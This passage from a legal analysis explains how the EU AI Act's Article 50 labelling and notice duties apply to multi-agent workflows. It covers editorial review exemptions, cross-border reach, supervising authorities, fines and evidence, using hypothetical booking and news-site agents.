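- It aims to inform the public by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.
- It concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services, health, the environment or consumer safety.

The subagent's e-mails to hotels do not meet the first condition because they are private correspondence, which the Commission excludes even when it is professional. Ana's summary does not meet it either. The Commission gives the similar example of a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, which is excluded even if it is about an election. Internal company texts and messages to a small closed group are also outside the duty.

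The labelling duty can start to apply to a text later, even if its wording has not changed. If a newspaper pastes the chatbot's election summary into an article, the newspaper is publishing the summary and must consider whether to label it. Hotel H's AI-written description of its rooms would normally need no label, because it is advertising. That could change if the description claims the hotel is carbon-neutral, since the Commission's exclusion for product descriptions does not cover claims about sustainability, health or consumer safety.

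### A council report by three agents

A local news site uses three agents, each from a different company, to cover its town council. The research agent collects the minutes and the budget, the writing agent drafts a report, and the editing agent corrects it. The site then posts the report publicly.

The site is the deployer of all three agents, because it takes responsibility for using them and for what happens to their outputs. Its authority over them does not depend on technical control, and in paragraph 12 the European Commission expressly includes "decentralised workflows". The site therefore cannot avoid the duty by showing that the agents run on other companies' servers, or that the writing agent chose on its own which facts to put first. A freelancer who runs the agents on the site's behalf and under its control does not become a separate deployer.

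The answer changes if the site buys finished reports from a news agency. If the agency alone decides whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer and the site only distributes its work. The agency should then take proportionate steps to make sure that readers see the label, for example through its contract with the site. If the site instead orders reports and specifies that three AI agents must write them, it has made at least part of the decision itself. The Guidelines have no rule for shared authority, but the site would struggle to argue that it only commissioned an article.

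The published report needs only one label for readers, however many agents worked on it. The research agent's notes need no label because they stay inside the newsroom. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, the Code places the label above or at the top of the text, near the headline, or in the colophon, the notice that names the publisher. The colophon is a risky choice if it is on another page, because readers must be able to notice the label when they first see the text.

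Companies may use free EU icons for their labels, but using an icon does not by itself establish compliance. The European Commission recommends the "fully AI-generated" icon for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, and gives AI-generated news summaries as an example. The three agents' report would fit that description. If an agent had rewritten parts of a journalist's article, the icon for partially modified content would be more accurate.

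For text, the labelling duty also depends on the date of publication. If the agents wrote the report in July 2026 and the site published it in September, the report needs a label because the duty applies to text published after 2 August. A deep fake that the site generated in July would not need one.

### When an editor's approval replaces the label

The site can publish the report without a label if either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The wording of Article 50(4) requires both review or control and editorial responsibility, although the European Commission's page about the icons could suggest that either is enough. That page describes text that needs a label as text with no human review "and" no editorial responsibility.

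Human review has to include checking the facts. For the council report, someone who understands local government would compare the vote and the budget figures with the minutes. Editorial control means someone, such as an editor-in-chief, can approve, change or reject the report on its substance and uses that power. A written editorial policy that nobody applied to this report would not count.

The editing agent's work does not count either, even if the agent finds more errors than a person would. Paragraph 135 excludes automated review, and the European Commission gives an example almost the same as this case, in which another AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles and a human editor only checks the grammar. The exclusion makes sense because the exemption relies on a person's judgement and on someone who answers for the result. An accurate editing agent can still help the editor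 by listing the source of each figure, as long as she checks the substance herself.

Under paragraph 136, the exemption also no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor's approval.

| What happens to the report | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| The editing agent revises it and the site posts it automatically | Yes |
| An editor corrects only the spelling | Yes |
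| An editor checks the facts and approves it, and the site takes editorial responsibility | No |
| After this approval, an agent adds a paragraph on the budget | Yes, unless the editor reviews the new version |
| After this approval, software corrects a typing error | No |

The fourth row can easily apply to a site that leaves its agents running. If the research agent finds revised budget figures overnight and the writing agent updates the report, readers in the morning see a version that no editor approved. The site could prevent this by locking approved reports and sending each update back to the editor. A summary for social media also needs the editor's review, because an AI-generated summary can need a label even when a human wrote the original article.

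The Commission exempts AI translations from marks, but it lists a human-reviewed translation of an article among the texts covered by the editorial exemption. An unreviewed translation of the council report would therefore seem to need a visible label, although its provider need not mark it.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The site should publish the name and contact details of whoever holds it, which may be a company or a role such as editor-in-chief. These details may appear in the website's terms and conditions, but a label would not be acceptable there.

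Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories must have policies for review or control before publication, but media companies may use their existing editorial procedures. A small news site with a working editorial process may have little to add. A company that publishes AI-written market commentary without editors has more to do. It can label the text or document a qualified review, a choice PPC Land describes as structural.

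The exemption covers only text. If an agent illustrates the report with a realistic picture of the mayor at a meeting that never took place, the site must label the picture even if the editor-in-chief approved it.

### Private users and platforms

Private users are not deployers, so they need not label anything. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, use becomes professional when someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it or otherwise acts in a business, trade or occupation. A blogger who earns €50 a month from advertising could therefore be a deployer. Audience size does not matter, so a hobbyist with 100,000 readers and no income is not a deployer. A professional deployer's duties also cover people who act for it, so a company cannot avoid labels by having staff post from their own accounts.

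In its May draft of the Guidelines, the European Commission took a stricter view of private deep fakes. It said that an activity must be both personal and non-professional to be exempt, and that a public deep fake which might influence debate on a matter of public interest is not purely personal. Under the draft, a resident who criticised local policy by posting a deep fake of the mayor on social media would have had to label it. The final Guidelines still require the activity to be both personal and non-professional, but list deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity as exempt. Paragraph 19 gives no reason for the change, and a court could still prefer the earlier reading.

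Platforms that only carry content are not deployers either, so they do not have to follow the request to keep marks and labels intact. The European Commission also encourages them to help people detect AI content. But a platform becomes a deployer if it generates images for its own marketing.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills the gap. It requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and one measure they may choose is to prominently mark realistic false images, sound and video. These markings can cover a private person's deep fake, whatever tool produced it. The provision does not mention text.

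### When a private user's agent publishes

Suppose a resident tells a personal agent to read the council's minutes each week and post a report on a public page. She earns nothing from it and never reads the posts. Even if the agent published the same words as the news site's three agents, nobody would have to label them, because the resident is not a deployer and the platform only carries the text.

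The agent's provider must still mark the posts, as on Moltbook, and build in a notice if the agent can reply to comments. Neither duty ensures that someone who only reads the posts will see that an AI wrote them.

The main argument for closing the gap is that a false report can mislead readers whether or not its publisher earns money. Agents also weaken an assumption behind the private exemption, that one person can publish only so much. A resident who once wrote a post a week could now have an agent cover every council in the region. That is close to the manipulation "at scale" that the Commission names among the risks behind Article 50.

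However, the exemption is in the Act itself, in Articles 2(10) and 3(4), so the Commission could not simply remove it. A wider duty would also burden ordinary political speech. The resident with the deep fake of the mayor may be joking, and even the lighter rule for satire would require her to know about it and disclose the deep fake in an appropriate way. Authorities would have to supervise millions of private accounts under a law written largely for products and businesses. Harmful content that falls under the exemption is still subject to national rules on personality rights and crime.

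Returning to the May draft would not solve the problem in any case, because its reasoning on public debate mentioned only deep fakes, and the resident's council reports are text.

A duty on providers would suit agents better. The legislature could require providers to make agents add a visible label by default when they publish without human review, just as Article 50(1) requires a notice when an agent talks to people. The resident would not need to know the law, and the agent could omit the label when she had rewritten the post herself. Munch reports that the Code already encourages providers to offer users an optional function for adding visible labels. Making that function the default would label the posts of a resident who leaves her agent running, though someone determined to deceive could still copy the text and post it by hand.

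## Who is answerable when the chain crosses companies and borders?

N must inform Marek even if it has no office in the EU, provided it sells the subagent there or could foresee that people there would use its output. That duty is harder to enforce, because P, N and B may answer to different authorities and the Act does not require N to keep the messages that would prove a breach.

### When does the Act apply to a company outside the EU?

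Article 2(1)(a) of the Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever they are based. Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Which point matters for N depends largely on P. If P is a Portuguese company and N, based in Canada, sells it access to the subagent, N has supplied a system for use on the EU market in the course of business. Point (a) then applies, and N is in the same position as a provider based in Lisbon.

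Suppose P is Canadian too. P has placed its assistant on the EU market by offering it to consumers in Lisbon, but N could argue that it has only supplied a Canadian customer. If that is right, N's duties depend on point (c). Ana reads the subagent's paragraph in Lisbon. If Marek's hotel is in Kraków, he also reads and answers the subagent's question in the EU, so people in the EU use both outputs.

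Read literally, point (c) would cover almost any provider whose system produces text that somebody in the EU uses. In paragraph 10 of the Guidelines, the European Commission excludes cases that rest only on "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use", if the provider has not put the system on the market or into service in the EU. Article 2 contains no such limit. Recital 22 gives the Commission's exclusion some support by referring to output intended for use in the Union, but a court could still read Article 2 more strictly.

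Four facts would help to decide whether N can rely on the limit:

- **P's customers.** If P told N that it serves European travellers, N foresaw the use.
- **The subagent's task.** A subagent built to negotiate with hotels worldwide will write to hotels in the EU unless N restricts it.
- **N's own data.** If N runs the subagent on its servers, it can see the messages to Kraków. After the first hundred, it can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.
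- **N's terms, and whether N enforces them.** If N blocks European addresses and P gets around the block, the use is unauthorised. A clause against European use is much weaker evidence if N keeps charging P for European bookings.

We think point (c) would cover N in most versions of the booking, because the subagent's purpose is to write to hotels. It would not cover N if N sold a subagent for dealing with suppliers in Brazil and one supplier forwarded an e-mail to a colleague in Milan.

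The hotel's location matters too. If Marek worked in Marrakesh and N were covered only by point (c), the subagent's paragraph for Ana would still be output used in the EU, and N would have to mark it. But it would be hard to argue that N owed a notice to a receptionist in Morocco.

Paragraph 10 also leaves authorities free to treat a system's outputs as non-compliant even when the foreign provider has no duty. The Commission does not explain what would follow. An authority might, for example, ask P to stop using those outputs in a product P sells in the EU.

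Paragraph 13 sets a similar limit for foreign deployers, who may have to label deep fakes and published text. They must comply if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output, for instance because they direct or authorise its distribution there. According to the Commission, posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet is enough. A Canadian hotel that puts a misleading AI-generated picture of a room on its public website may therefore have to label it, even if nearly all its guests are Canadian. The hotel would not have to do so if the picture reached the EU only through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

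### Which authority supervises which agent?

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, enforce most of Article 50. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for EU institutions, and the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems.

The AI Office's share grew in 2026. Under Article 75(1), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

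- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or that are themselves one.

The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and certain systems that police forces or financial institutions provide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the change has applied since 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. A footnote in the Guidelines describes the AI Office's role more narrowly, mentioning only models and systems from the same provider. A company that relied on the footnote could therefore be wrong about which authority oversees it.

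The AI Office supervises deployers of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. National authorities supervise other deployers, so two authorities can be responsible for checking the same picture. For example, if hotel H uses an image generator to make a deep fake of a room, and the generator's maker also built the underlying model, the AI Office checks the maker's mark and a national authority checks the hotel's label.

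The hotel booking could involve even more authorities. The table uses invented facts about each company.

| Agent | Who made the model? | Who supervises the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| P's assistant | P | AI Office |
| N's subagent | A company unrelated to N | National authorities |
| B's booking agent | Another company in B's group | AI Office |

If P switched to another company's model, national authorities would normally take over supervising its assistant from the AI Office, although Ana would notice no difference. The AI Office would keep supervising the assistant if it were part of a very large booking platform.

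N may have to answer to several national authorities, because its subagent writes to hotels in Kraków, Vienna and Madrid. The Act has no equivalent of the data protection rule that gives one national authority the lead in cross-border cases. The Act's provision on joint investigations concerns high-risk systems, so the Polish and Spanish authorities would have to rely on the general cooperation rules of EU product law.

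The authorities could also disagree, with one adopting the narrow reading of paragraph 31 and the other the broad reading. If an authority restricts a system on its market, Article 81 allows other authorities to object and the Commission to decide whether the measure is justified. The law firm CMS expects this procedure to solve most problems of harmonisation, but still predicts some differences in the first years (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). The procedure does not cover a disagreement that only affects fines.

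If the AI Office is responsible, a national authority that suspects P of a breach cannot pursue P directly. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

### Have member states named their authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities under the Act, but many had not clearly done so shortly before Article 50 began to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact, the national authorities that handle contacts under the Act, covered eight of the 27 member states. By 17 June, the website artificialintelligenceact.eu classed the designations as clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria was among the six because it had not appointed a market surveillance authority,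 although it had set up an advice desk for companies and the public.

CMS, by contrast, reports that all member states complied and notified about 2,000 authorities. The figure appears to include many bodies that already supervised products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Marek can't tell from it which of them would handle a missing notice from a booking agent. Some states plan to make this simpler. A Spanish draft law, for example, would make the country's AI supervision agency responsible for Article 50.

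Some of the gaps may have closed since the June count, which was made before Article 50 applied. The European Commission may bring infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline, according to its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Such a case could take years, and until a state appoints an authority, nobody there can properly investigate N.

### Complaints

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant need not have dealt with the AI system, so Marek, the hotel, a competitor of N and a consumer organisation can all complain.

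The right to complain is fairly weak. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle Marek to a decision or compensation. He may also not know where to send the complaint, because the responsible authority depends partly on who made the model behind the subagent, which a receptionist has no way of finding out. A sensible authority would forward a complaint that another authority should handle.

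Ana has another route through Article 110, which adds the Act to the EU directive on representative actions. Under that directive, qualified organisations can sue traders on behalf of consumers. The Omnibus made this article apply from 27 July 2026. A consumer organisation could sue P if P's assistant had passed itself off as human to thousands of travellers. Like the other consumer rules, Article 110 does not help Marek.

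### Fines and other measures

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower figure applies. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, although the Guidelines mention it only for SMEs.

| Size of company | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
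|---|---|---|---|
| SME | €20 million | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Large | €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| Large | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

These are upper limits. Authorities must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and what technical measures the company had taken. They must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement. This should help N if three countries investigate the same missing notice, but it does not prevent a second fine. Member states may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

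If a company ignores the AI Office's decisions, the Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Collecting a fine from N may be difficult if N has no assets in the EU. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but N's subagent is not high-risk. Authorities can probably put more pressure on N through its access to the EU market. Under Article 79, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authority first orders the company to correct the breach, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can restrict the system or withdraw it from the national market. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities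 elsewhere in the EU must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

Article 79 applies to systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It lists non-compliance with Article 50 among the possible reasons for a measure, so the legislature evidently expected some breaches to qualify, though N could argue that a question about late check-in poses no such risk. Losing P as a European customer might cost N more than a fine.

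The public may learn more about the AI Office's cases than about national ones. The AI Office must publish its decisions on infringements and on binding commitments, including the names of the parties and any penalties. Member states must report their fines to the European Commission each year, but the Act does not require them to publish those reports. The Commission plans to review the Guidelines in light of enforcement and court rulings, and could use that review to clarify paragraph 31.

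### What would prove that Marek had no notice?

An authority would have to establish that N's subagent wrote the question and that Marek answered without having been told that an AI had written it. No single company is likely to have all the evidence:

- N's log can show the message as the subagent sent it, and which version of the e-mail template was in use.
- B's log can show the message as it arrived and as it appeared on Marek's screen.
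- The hotel's records can show when Marek replied and to which address.
- P's records can show whether it told the subagent to hide that it was an AI.

Comparing N's log with B's log matters most. If the notice is missing from both, N never sent it. If N's log contains the notice but Marek's screen did not show it, B's software removed it, and the authority has to decide whether N should have foreseen this. A screenshot from Marek would prove what he saw but not who was responsible.

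Finding the author can also take several steps. An e-mail signed "Sofia from reservations" may come from P's address even though N's subagent wrote it. A watermark would not help because the question is too short to carry one. A cryptographic signature would identify the sender if N used one. Otherwise, the authority would have to start with the company behind the address and ask which suppliers it used.

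### Must anyone keep these records?

The Act's rules on automatic logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents apply to high-risk systems, so it does not require N, P or B to keep message logs for agents that are not high-risk. Under Article 72, monitoring should, where relevant, include how a system interacts with other AI systems. Such monitoring would be useful in the hotel booking, but Article 72 does not cover N's subagent.

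Article 50 contains no separate duty to keep records. The Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to show how they comply, but only with the rules on marks and labels. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises businesses to review their user notices and document their approach to compliance, which is good advice but not a legal requirement.

The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data and documents. The Omnibus lists this power in addition to those of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities do not automatically have it under the Act. An order cannot recover anything the company has already deleted. If P and B answer to the AI Office and N does not, the AI Office could secure P's and B's records on either side of the missing message, but not N's records.

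Authorities can partly make up for lost logs by testing the agent. Under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, they may obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the Act allows them to use this power remotely. An official could pose as a hotel, wait for the subagent's first e-mail and see whether it contains a notice. Because Article 50(1) concerns the system's design, this test could be better evidence than one receptionist's memory. But it would only show how the subagent behaves now, not whether the version that wrote to Marek gave a notice, since N could have added one the week before the test.

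N therefore has its own reasons to keep dated copies of its notice templates and settings. They contain little or no personal data, take up hardly any space, and N could use them to show that the notice was in place on the day. Five years would be sensible because the AI Office has that long to impose penalties, although national limits may differ. The messages themselves are more sensitive, since they can include Marek's name and what he wrote. Data protection law requires N to have a reason for keeping them and to delete them when that reason ends, so a few months is easier to justify than five years.

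P can use a contract to require N to keep these records. Neither P nor N can require B to keep them, and B's log may be the only record of what Marek saw.
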